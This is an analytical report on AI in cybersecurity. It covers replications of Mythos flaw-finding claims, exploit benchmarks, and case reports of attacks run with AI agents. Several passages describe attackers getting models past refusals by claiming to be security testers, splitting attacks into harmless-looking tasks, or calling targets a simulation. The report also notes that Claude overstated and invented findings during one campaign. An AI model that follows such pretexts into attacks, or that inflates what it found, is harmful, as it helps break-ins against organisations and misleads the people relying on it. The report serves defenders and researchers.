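Stanislav Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reported giving the flawed FreeBSD and OpenBSD functions to eight cheaper models. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw, and Kimi K2 worked out part of it. Fort concluded that a company's advantage lies in the system around the model rather than in the model.

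Fort helped the models considerably by picking out the right function from a whole operating system and adding hints, such as advice to consider what happens when numbers wrap around. He acknowledges that this makes the results an upper bound on what the models could do alone, but argues that a good system would narrow the search in much the same way before calling the model. The models' output covered how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none of them built or ran an exploit, so the test is evidence about finding flaws and only slightly about exploiting them.

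Chase Brower, a reader, then found a more serious problem when he gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function and it still reported a flaw. Fort tested this more systematically and published the result. Six models examined each version three times. They were right about the flawed version in all 18 runs, but right about the repaired one in only 6. Most of the models strongly tended to report a flaw whether or not one was there, which makes the original eight out of eight much less impressive. Only GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes on either version.

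In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, the company led by Isaac Evans, tested five models on the same two flaws without the hints. The models, which included Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, each made eight attempts to find the vulnerability in a complete file. None described either flaw fully and correctly. They did much better, especially on the FreeBSD flaw, when Semgrep gave them only the function that contained the flaw.

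A third company got a different result. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model first divided a file into pieces, and a separate copy then examined each piece, with permission to open other files. Opus 4.6 took part in both companies' tests, so its results show how much the method matters:

| What Opus 4.6 received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
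|---|---|---|
| The whole file (Semgrep) | Named the right function in 7 of 8 attempts, but never as its main finding | Missed in all 8 attempts |
| The function alone (Semgrep) | Named the right function in all 8 attempts | Described fully in 1 of 8 attempts, mostly in the other 7 |
| The file in pieces it had chosen (Vidoc Security) | Found in 3 of 3 attempts | Found in 3 of 3 attempts |

The companies graded their own results by different standards and made few attempts. A model that finds a flaw in one of every ten attempts has a 43% chance of missing it eight times in a row. Still, a model on sale before Mythos could apparently find even the subtle OpenBSD flaw with a fairly simple method, for less than $30 per file. GPT-5.4 failed on OpenBSD in all three of Vidoc's attempts, and both models only partly succeeded on FFmpeg.

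Both companies already knew which file to search, whereas Anthropic did not. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of its thousand OpenBSD runs looked at the right file, so nobody outside Anthropic can compare Mythos's success rate on that file with Opus 4.6's. Vidoc also didn't report how many false alarms its method produced from the other pieces, including 41 in the FreeBSD file.

AISLE next tried searching without knowing where to look. Its *System Over Model* reports that its software scanned a whole codebase with small models and repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw. In OpenBSD, it reports only candidate flaws. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an outsider's attempt to repeat this on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. The models found the flaw on a second run, but listed it among many false alarms. A maintainer has to check every entry in such a list, unlike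 an expert who already knows which flaw to look for.

### GPT-5.5 and the lead in exploits

At the end of April, AISI published results showing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, was close to Mythos on the 32-step range. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Bruce Schneier made the same comparison in Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), and added that a smaller, cheaper model was just as good if the user gave it more support.

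AISI's tests don't quite support that title. They consist mostly of hacking puzzles and simulated networks, and a model can do well on them without discovering an unknown flaw in a large body of source code. There was also some confusion about which version of Mythos people meant. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of the model. In other comparisons, both models scored near the maximum, so any gap between them was hard to see.

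Claude Mythos did better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws in a harder test, ExploitBench. The test, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a description of each flaw and earns credit for each step towards running its own commands on the target. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that, with occasional nudges from a person, Mythos completed every step for 21 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 for two. Without nudges, Mythos's average score fell only slightly, from 9.90 to 9.55 out of 16, while GPT-5.5's fell from 5.51 to 4.30.

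On *ExploitGym*, which covers a wider range of software, Mythos's lead is much smaller, at 157 working exploits to 120. *ExploitGym*'s main comparison also switches off standard defences, according to Epoch AI, whereas ExploitBench leaves them on. Mythos's advantage may therefore be greatest against well-defended targets, though two benchmarks with different tasks can't establish that.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploiting flaws, into one index. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. The ranges overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain. Epoch AI calls Mythos a clear advance in writing exploits but says it is unclear how much better the model is at finding flaws.

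The penetration-testing company XBOW has some evidence on how well Mythos finds flaws. Anthropic gave it early access to the model, and *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes how ten XBOW experts tested it. XBOW used web applications with known flaws and counted a success only when the model demonstrated a flaw on a running copy of the site. Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. If Opus 4.6 had missed 40 flaws out of 100 without the source code, for example, Mythos would have missed about 23.

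Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller when XBOW counted attempts, but clearer when it counted the tokens each model used. The lead almost disappeared when XBOW compared cost, because Anthropic planned to charge five times as much for Mythos as for an Opus model. For many tasks, a customer would do better to run GPT-5.5 for longer. This weakens the case for restricting access to Mythos where attackers can make repeated attempts, as they usually can when searching source code on their own machines.

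### One flaw in curl, 271 in Firefox

Mythos also searched programs whose maintainers reported the results, and the two best-known cases appear to contradict each other. One is curl, a data-transfer tool included in a huge number of other programs. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, writes that Mythos reported five vulnerabilities, but the maintainers accepted only one, of low severity. He saw no evidence that Mythos found more, or more advanced, flaws than the AI tools that had examined curl before it, and concluded that the announcement had been very successful marketing.

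Mythos's defenders replied that curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there was little left to find. But AISLE searched curl after the maintainers had fixed the flaw Mythos had found, and found six more that received CVE numbers. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18 flaws in all, four of medium severity and the rest low. Mythos had missed most or all of them. The comparison isn't controlled, since nobody has published how much computing each search used, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Mythos was far better than every other system at finding flaws.

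Firefox's developers, by contrast, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from between 20 and 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes 271 of these to Mythos, all fixed in a single release. People outside Mozilla reported 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 through its own searches, about a third of them with Mythos, which raises the model's share of the month's fixes from 64% to about 73%.

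Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. It assumes that such bugs are exploitable with enough effort, and its engineers generally don't build exploits to check. Most of these bugs would not let an attacker take over Firefox on their own, because the browser runs each site's code in a sandbox, a restricted area that an attacker needs further flaws to escape. Mozilla's logs show AI models repeatedly trying one kind of escape and failing because of an earlier change by the developers. The Firefox figures are therefore strong evidence about finding and fixing bugs, but provide little evidence about exploiting them.

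Mozilla's bug-fix counts also don't separate Mythos's contribution from that of Mozilla's own team. The team had already found many serious bugs with search software built around Opus 4.6, and monthly fixes had risen to between 60 and 70 by February. Mozilla credits both better models and its own better methods. Nobody has reported what Opus 4.6 would have found in April with the same software and the same amount of computing. Epoch AI sees this problem across Project Glasswing. High and critical CVEs from 21 notable organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply.

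A count of CVE numbers alone would miss most of the Firefox result. Mozilla groups bugs that it discovers itself under shared CVE numbers, and three of those numbers covered 316 bugs in that release, including the 271 from Mythos.

### Triage and repair

Before 2026, maintainers complained mainly about plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist. Mozilla writes that this changed within a few months, and Stenberg agrees. He says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts from the autumn that these false reports had almost disappeared since spring. All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months involved AI, he writes, and most were accurate. He now faced "high volume, high quality" reports, which he considers much harder to deal with.

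An accurate report can still describe a minor problem. In November, a free Anthropic service called OSS Scanner sent curl 45 vulnerability reports. Stenberg and his colleagues found that 41 of them, or 91%, described a genuine problem, close to the rate at which outside firms had accepted Mythos's findings in May. But they classed only five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and the other 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg said the problems were more theoretical than those that users report, and sometimes unlikely to matter in real use. One report was so wrong that its suggested fix would have introduced the flaw it described.

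Stenberg did not know which model the scanner used, and curl had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Even so, the result shows how much a count of vulnerabilities depends on who is counting. Anthropic's contractors could be right that a flaw exists, while a maintainer who knows how people use the program could also be right that it hardly matters. Ziegler noticed something similar at XBOW, where Mythos rejected false alarms better than many earlier models but tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings. Epoch AI, however, considers fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity to be Mythos's main advantages for defenders.

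Repair has been the slowest step. By 22 May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports from the open-source search, and 97 fixes had gone in. Even if all 97 came in the six and a half weeks after the announcement, the rest would take about two years at that pace. The pace may well have risen later, since many fixes were probably under way. But the restriction was supposed to allow time for repairs, and more than nine in ten of the reported flaws were still open on 22 May, when a comparable model had already been on general sale for weeks.

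Well-staffed projects coped better. More than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort, and others checked reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. curl has far fewer people, and in October Stenberg described its main maintainers as overloaded and close to their limit. From 26 October, the project asked people to report less serious flaws in public so that more volunteers could help. Stenberg admits that this will give attackers slightly longer to use those flaws before a fix comes out.

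### Schneier's position, and who had something to gain

Bruce Schneier, whose blog many practitioners read, is the best-known critic of the Mythos announcement. He has called it marketing hype, citing AISLE's test as evidence. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, says that AISLE replicated many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper public models. Those models did recognise the flaws in code that somebody had already selected, but AISLE didn't replicate the exploits or, at that point, the search for vulnerable code.

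Schneier accepts that AI has become good at finding flaws, as his comparison with GPT-5.5 assumes. He objects to the idea that one company's model is unique. His essay argues that decisions about releasing models like Mythos are too important for one company to make, that they will probably lead to regulation, and that companies should meanwhile share much more of their data. It doesn't demand that Anthropic release Mythos to everyone. A safety researcher could agree with all of this. If cheap models can do the same work, attackers have that ability too, and the danger is more widespread than Anthropic said. Vidoc Security draws that conclusion from its own test and tells defenders to prepare for it.

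Schneier is also reportedly an adviser to AISLE, which is relevant when he cites its research. AISLE competes with Anthropic for the same kind of work and benefits if customers believe that the model matters less than the system around it. AISLE's later comparison, *"Mythos" at Home*, counts three CVEs for each company in one FreeBSD release cycle. Vidoc sells a product similar to AISLE's. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, found that models work better when conventional software first selects the code to examine. XBOW, which tests live websites, found that access to the live site matters more than access to the source code.

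Anthropic had the most to gain, since it was selling the model its own researchers were assessing. It invited XBOW to test Mythos and says it also worked with the makers of the exploit benchmarks to measure the model. Mozilla had received bug reports from Anthropic since February and had early access to Mythos. Stenberg sells support for curl, though he has no obvious reason to understate the number of flaws in it. AISLE makes software that checks changes to curl's code.

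Several of the most useful results went against the interests of the people who published them. Fort reported the false alarms on repaired code, which weakened his main example. Ziegler reported that Mythos was poor value for many tasks, although Anthropic had given XBOW early access. Carlini and colleagues described the exploits that Mythos couldn't write. These results deserve more trust than each company's conclusion that the industry needs its product.

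### What later models changed

In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which Epoch AI describes as modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks. By September there was also GPT-6 Astra, which found several zero-days in widely used software when Irregular tested it. Several companies now have models that find serious flaws, whether or not Opus 4.6 could have found the OpenBSD flaw. That question still matters for judging Anthropic's decision in April, and for deciding whether the next company to restrict a model is keeping anything from attackers.

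The curl project also shows how quickly a verdict on one model can go out of date. In the autumn, it fixed what Stenberg calls one of its worst flaws in a long time, which could let a malicious server run commands on a computer that was uploading data to it. Luna Tong of Anthropic had found the flaw with OSS Scanner. Stenberg praised the report, and rated the flaw high rather than critical because an attack requires so many conditions that an attempt would most likely just crash the program. A few weeks later, after the same service sent the 45 mostly trivial reports, he wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if such reports kept coming.

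## Case reports of attacks run with AI

A model that finds flaws in Firefox may not be useful to a criminal. The evidence that attackers do use AI comes from case reports, in which an AI company, a security firm or a government agency describes a particular break-in or group of attackers. Practitioners ask for this kind of evidence, but many dismissed the best-known early report, partly because outsiders could check so little of it. Outsiders could check more in the cases from autumn 2026.

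### The group Anthropic called GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected people using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. It spent ten days tracing the operation and banned the accounts as it found them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), published that November, attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

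The attackers built software around Claude that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of the model. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. People chose the targets and made a few later decisions: whether to go from scouting a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to get further in, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, while a person spent five to twenty minutes on it.

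Anthropic concluded from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests that AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At the peak, Claude was carrying out several operations per second, which no person could do by hand. The company's public statement, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks*, gave the rate as "thousands of requests per second", whereas the full report describes thousands of requests at a rate of several per second. The lower rate is enough to support Anthropic's argument, but the discrepancy gave further grounds for doubt to people who already suspected exaggeration.

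Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The mistakes also make Claude's 80 to 90% share of the work less impressive, because that share includes time spent on false findings.

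### What the critics wanted to see

Several security experts objected to Anthropic's announcement within days. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the researcher Daniel Card called it a marketing stunt. Kevin Beaumont, a security expert, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, who didn't believe that attackers could get a model to do things nobody else could. He said everyone else had to deal with "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips".

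Kevin Beaumont's complaint was the most useful to defenders. With indicators, other organisations could have searched their own records for the same group, and other investigators could have linked it to earlier break-ins. But indicators would not have shown how much of the work AI did, because nobody can tell from an address in a victim's log whether a person or a model sent the request. To check the percentage, outsiders would have needed the record of what the attackers asked Claude and what it did in response, which Anthropic had but they did not.

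Even Anthropic could measure only part of the work, because it sees only what people do with Claude. If the attackers spent a month building their software, or did some hacking by hand or with another company's model, that work would not appear in Anthropic's records. The 80 to 90% figure is therefore best understood as a share of the activity Anthropic could see.

Another common objection was that the attackers used ordinary tools. Anthropic's report had already conceded that the toolkit was mostly open-source programs and that the group's own development went into connecting them to Claude. But it drew the opposite conclusion from the critics, arguing that because anyone can download these programs, other groups could copy the method once they had a capable model. Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security firm Sophos, accepted part of each argument. He told TechRadar that defenders faced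 nothing new, since an agent had replaced the person who would normally run the tools, but that they had much less time to spot the attack.

Tentler's objection has held up least well. He based his disbelief on his own experience of what models would do in 2025, and models have since completed long simulated attacks on their own. The report also contained part of the answer to his objection. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by lying about who they were, and they were hindered by things Claude made up. They succeeded against only a handful of about 30 targets, so they hardly had a model that did whatever they wanted.

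Anthropic went furthest beyond its evidence when it wrote that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. Anthropic itself described GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so the case shows what such a group could do with Claude but is weak evidence about less experienced groups.

### The paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware

Practitioners were already wary of figures like Anthropic's because of a withdrawn paper by Safe Security and MIT Sloan researchers. The paper attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI, but critics never got a clear account of its data or its criteria for calling an attack AI-driven.

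AI's measured share of attacks depends as much on the rule for counting an attack as AI-run as on the data. Imagine 100 ransomware attacks. In 70 of them, the criminals used a chatbot to improve the wording of an email or a threat. In 15 of those 70, they also used it to write code, and in three of those 15 they let an agent choose the commands. AI's share is then 70%, 15% or 3%, depending on which uses count, even though the records are the same and accurate. If researchers label whole gangs instead of attacks, the share can rise further, because all of a gang's attacks would count even if it used AI only once.

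Anthropic's claim, unlike the ransomware figure, concerned a single operation. The company had records of it and could describe the sequence of events, and it didn't say how many other attackers worked this way. But both claims included an 80% figure, both came from companies with something to sell, and in both cases outsiders asked for the underlying data and couldn't get it. A practitioner who had just seen the ransomware figure discredited had some reason to give Anthropic's announcement little weight, but not to dismiss it entirely, because the flaws in Safe Security's paper are not evidence about what happened on Anthropic's servers.

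### Servers that criminals left open

Some later evidence came from attackers' carelessness, so it depended much less on the AI companies' honesty. In August 2026, *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (Satter, 2026) described a server that a new ransomware gang, Aur0ra, had accidentally exposed to the internet. The Israeli security company Gambit found 28 chat sessions there between the gang and the coding agent Cursor, dating from April and May. The hackers told the agent that their targets were part of a simulation, and it then carried out hundreds of malicious operations for them, though it refused a handful of requests.

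Reuters read parts of the chats and identified six of the seven victims, none of which responded to its questions. It could not determine how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins. Eyal Sela of Gambit guessed that the agent made the hackers 30 to 50% faster. According to Gambit, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which the AI Security Institute had measured an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. Evidently, a model that can't reliably finish long tasks can still help a criminal who gives it one short job at a time.

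A larger case in October involved much less human work. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge searched the internet for exposed control panels of Cairn, an open-source platform for coordinating AI agents, and found about two dozen that people were using for malicious activity. He could watch the agents at work. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a syndicated Reuters investigation, reports that the busiest operator had been attacking online shops and other commercial sites since 25 September, with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites and got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies.

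A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. At that rate, the successful attacks alone took some 2,300 hours of agent work within about three weeks, more than a person on a normal schedule works in a year. Fagerland estimated that the whole campaign cost roughly $5,000, or about $50 for each success and $4 for each attempt. The attacks succeeded against about one site in 12, which fits the reasoning about friction, in which cheap attempts make up for a high failure rate.

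Outsiders could verify a good deal of this. Reuters worked out the victims' identities from the exposed panels rather than relying on NorForge, whose report didn't name them. Five companies acknowledged an incident or an investigation:

- Deere, which makes farm equipment, said it had taken remedial action and had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information.
- SharkNinja, a home appliance company, said the attack had affected a separate site with product support information only.
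- Cummins, an engine manufacturer, was investigating a report of a possible attack on a site that an outside supplier ran for it.
- Two smaller businesses confirmed that they had been victims.

These replies also show that "hacked over 100 companies" may include only minor breaches at some of them. Getting into a product support site is much less serious than controlling Deere's or SharkNinja's internal network. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker stole, if any.

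According to the Arabic news site Arab 48, NorForge's cost figure was approximate because the company had no actual usage figures, and it inferred which model the agents used from a label on one of the panels. Across the 14 panels it analysed more closely, NorForge documented over 1,100 attack projects and estimated that about 10% of the tasks succeeded, though the goals and the standards for success varied. The motives seemed financial, and there was no clear sign of a government sponsor.

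Most of what critics said about GTG-1002 doesn't apply to the Cairn case. A news agency could inspect the agents' activity, some victims confirmed it, and the company that reported it didn't make the model. The case also counters Tentler's objection, because the agents kept working for hours with hardly any direction. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, had assumed that such agents would need supervision. In one attack, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems, found a neglected control panel and identified a subtle flaw in it. "It's not script kiddie stuff," Fagerland said, using the term for unskilled people who run other people's tools.

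### ARTEX and the ConnectWise break-in

ARTEX is an open-source program for penetration testing, in which AI agents plan and carry out an attack. It has no model of its own, so users connect it to another company's. A developer known as Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies continue to spread. The developer said ARTEX was only for authorised testing.

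On 21 October, Microsoft announced that Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX in attacks on hundreds of organisations. The group had also broken into ConnectWise, whose software other companies use to manage their computers. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that most attempts failed, but that in several cases the group went from picking a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* notes that China's embassy in Washington did not immediately comment and that Beijing regularly denies such accusations.

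The ConnectWise break-in potentially exposed its customers' accounts in Microsoft's cloud. Each customer has a separate area there, called a tenant, and the number of tenants affected soon became confused. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* gives Microsoft's figure and separate ones from the security firm Huntress:

| What the figure counts | Number of tenants | Source |
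|---|---|---|
| Attempted sign-ins | More than 2,250 | Microsoft |
| Sign-in activity from the attackers' address, by 17 October | Almost 1,000 | Huntress |
| Successful sign-ins among those | More than 300 | Huntress |

The FBI issued a notice about ARTEX on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the notice described the break-in as having enabled access to more than 2,250 tenants. Microsoft had given that figure as a count of attempts. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) notes that Microsoft had also warned that a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean that anyone read or stole data.

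There is good evidence that the attack happened. Huntress saw it in its own customers' tenants. ConnectWise accepted that a group aligned with the Chinese state was probably responsible, although it relied partly on information from Microsoft. The FBI's notice includes indicators of compromise, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). An independent researcher also released free rules for detecting the tool. Kevin Beaumont had asked Anthropic for this kind of information a year earlier.

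It is less clear how much AI contributed. Storm-0940's automated password guessing made more than 151,000 attempts against 327 accounts, and none succeeded. The attackers got into the tenants with credentials stolen from ConnectWise's applications, and it was unclear how they stole them. Huntress saw them go through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and took this to be "a script working from a target list", which would not need AI. Microsoft credits ARTEX with speeding up several parts of the campaign. It may well have sped up the reconnaissance, but a group with the same credentials but no AI could probably have signed in to many of the same tenants.

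Another ARTEX case has better evidence about what the agents did. CrowdStrike, a large security firm, reported that a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda had used the tool against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of them, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). A much higher figure, about 140 breached targets, also circulated. When one route failed, the agents tried another. CrowdStrike also recovered transcripts in which an operator wrote instructions in Chinese at certain decision points, much as Anthropic had described for GTG-1002.

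In one of these intrusions, the planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens. The AI Security Institute had allowed models up to 100 million in its 32-step test. The two figures may not be directly comparable, since an agent rereads much of its own record as it works. Even so, the difference supports the researchers' argument that real attackers can spend more on a target than evaluators do.

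Old mistakes by the victims also helped the attackers. For an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 directory file containing keys that apparently nobody had changed since. The agent used them to read people's mail. The keys were the most valuable part of the attack, but the operator supplied them, and a competent hacker would have known how to use them.

Amazon's decoy systems also recorded ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes the largest campaign Amazon saw, in which attackers stole the keys that customers use to pay for AI models and used them to run agents that looked for more keys. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations and the theft of about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX, according to iAfrica. If those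 cases reach trial, a court may examine the suspects' use of the tool more closely than any security firm's customers could.

### CyberStrikeAI, step by step

In early November, the Russian security company Kaspersky described attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, another open-source testing tool that connects agents to a language model. Algérie360's *Cyberattaques pilotées par l'IA* (2026) dates the attacks to September and October. In its announcement, which the Russian site CNews carried, Kaspersky called its study the first detailed technical analysis of a real AI-automated attack on organisations.

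The attackers broke into a database server by hand, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. When they returned, they installed an implant, a small program that carries out commands sent from elsewhere. An AI model running on the attackers' own server generated the commands. Within two minutes, the implant had set itself up to stay on the machine and examined it. The agent then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, the agent took less than an hour to move between machines, collect credentials and copy out a database. The attackers gained control of the network's administrator accounts within three to four days of installing the implant.

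Three to four days is slow by the standards of ransomware crews, who on average spent less than 24 hours inside a victim's network in 2023, before they had agents like this. The activity came in quick bursts, but little seems to have happened for most of the time between them. Kaspersky's timings show that an agent can do five hours of mapping without a person at the keyboard, but not that the victim would have lost its data any later to a good human team.

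Kaspersky answered the earlier complaint about missing evidence better than Anthropic had, by publishing the chain of events in technical detail and the names under which its products detect the tool. It was also cautious about blame, and did not link the scripts to a known group even though they contained comments in Chinese. It could not confirm that one operator controlled all the servers. But the account comes only from Kaspersky, which sells the product it credits with noticing the attack. It lacks the independent support available in other cases, where Reuters looked through the control panel or Huntress saw the same intruder from another position.

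Each side could quote Nikita Nazarov, who leads Kaspersky's advanced threat research. He said attackers had until recently used AI mostly to prepare, by writing phishing emails or correcting code, but now used it at the core of the attack. He added that CyberStrikeAI relied on known techniques, which well-configured defences could detect.

### Is there anything new?

Practitioners often say that AI has brought no new attack paths, and the cases mostly support this. Anthropic, Kaspersky and CrowdStrike all described familiar techniques. Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work against hostile groups, pointed to speed as the change when the firm published its annual threat report in early 2026. In Express Computer's *2026 Crowdstrike global threat report* (2026), he says that AI is "compressing the time between intent and execution". The average time criminals took to get from the first machine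 to another fell to 29 minutes in 2025, but that figure covers criminal intrusions in general and does not isolate the effect of AI.

A few cases are exceptions in their methods. Google discovered attackers using AI to find unknown flaws and to write exploits from published fixes, which goes beyond running old tools. The agents that Fagerland watched worked out at least one attack he thought difficult. Stealing AI keys to pay for more theft is a new kind of business, though stealing credentials is an old crime. None of these cases required a new kind of defence.

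But a faster attack can defeat a defence that would have stopped a slower one. Suppose a company's monitoring raises an alarm at 10 in the evening and its analyst starts work at 8 the next morning. The analyst would usually have been in time to stop the ransomware crews of 2022, who typically took days. An intruder who used the same technique and set off the same alarm, but took only three hours to gain privileged access, would have it seven hours before the analyst arrived. The FBI made this point about ARTEX, which produces noisy traffic that may set off alarms but leaves little time to respond.

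The best-supported change is in the scale of attacks. One operator sent agents to more than 1,200 sites with a few lines of instructions, and CrowdStrike saw Vapor Panda's list of targets grow after the group adopted ARTEX. Small shops used to be protected because they were too much trouble to attack by hand. At about $4 an attempt, that protection is nearly gone. Practitioners' standard advice to fix known flaws and change old passwords is still right for these shops, but it has become more urgent for more people.

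There is less evidence that AI has created new attackers. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complicated operations, and the tool's design makes that plausible. However, Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, Vapor Panda was already an established espionage group, and Aur0ra's hackers gave their agent short instructions that suggested they knew what they wanted. The operator in the Cairn case might be a beginner, but leaving a control panel open shows carelessness rather than inexperience. To show that AI turns novices into serious attackers, an investigator would have to know what the person could do before using AI.

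AI safety researchers can accept nearly all of this and still worry, because an old technique that runs by itself against thousands of targets could do enough damage. Practitioners conclude from the familiar methods that familiar defences still work and are worth funding. These conclusions are compatible, but the two groups still disagree about how many organisations will put those defences in place before the attacks reach them.

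### What a case cannot say about frequency

A case report can prove that something happened at least once, but not how often it happens, because nobody chose the cases at random. Gambit and NorForge found their evidence on servers that criminals had left open, so they would miss criminals who were more careful. An AI company can report only on its own customers. According to the FBI, attackers using ARTEX mostly connected it to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, partly because those models lacked observable guardrails. Anthropic's investigators would not see attacks run through those models.

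AI also leaves few traces that victims could find. In the attacks that Kaspersky studied, the implant contained no AI and never contacted an AI service. An incident responder at one of the schools or universities would have found an ordinary remote-control program, and might have recorded the attack as an ordinary break-in. Many attacks run with AI could therefore be missing from the records.

Other errors make attacks run with AI seem more common than they are. Microsoft, Huntress and the FBI each describe the ConnectWise break-in, so a reader who adds up reports will count it three times. Researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles by early November, but that figure doesn't count attacks, and some of the consoles may belong to people testing systems with permission. Investigators also began to look for ARTEX and similar tools once they knew the names, so part of the rise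 in reported cases during October may be due to the extra searching.

Security companies have nevertheless begun again to publish estimates of the share of attacks that involve AI. In December 2026, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said that almost half of the attacks his company tracks are AI-assisted (Thoelcke, 2026, *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*). CrowdStrike investigates far more intrusions than most firms, so its figure deserves more attention than Safe Security's 80%. But the figure depends on the meaning of "assisted", which could cover anything from a translated email to an agent running the whole attack. CrowdStrike's annual report also found an 89% rise in the activity of "AI-enabled adversaries", which Express Computer's summary changed to an 89% surge in "AI-enabled attacks". The original measure could include attacks carried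 out without AI by groups that use it for other work.

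## Incident counts: criminal forums, disclosed flaws and the surge of October 2026

News coverage of break-ins tends to feature attackers who succeeded or who left a server open. Finding out how common AI is among criminals also requires looking at the many who try it and fail. Three researchers at British universities did this on the forums where people trade hacking tools and fraud schemes.

### What forum members did with AI

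Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from the cybercrime underground for AI terms and product names. They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Software grouped these threads by topic, and two researchers read 3,203 of them closely. Of those 3,203, 600 came from random samples, and a language model picked the other 2,603 as apparently about coding or hacking with AI. One of the two researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

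The threads that the model picked were long, detailed and mostly about coding with AI, while the random samples showed that other uses were far more common. Hughes and colleagues warn that the model's picks alone would have been wholly misleading. Judging the underground from a handful of striking cases carries the same risk.

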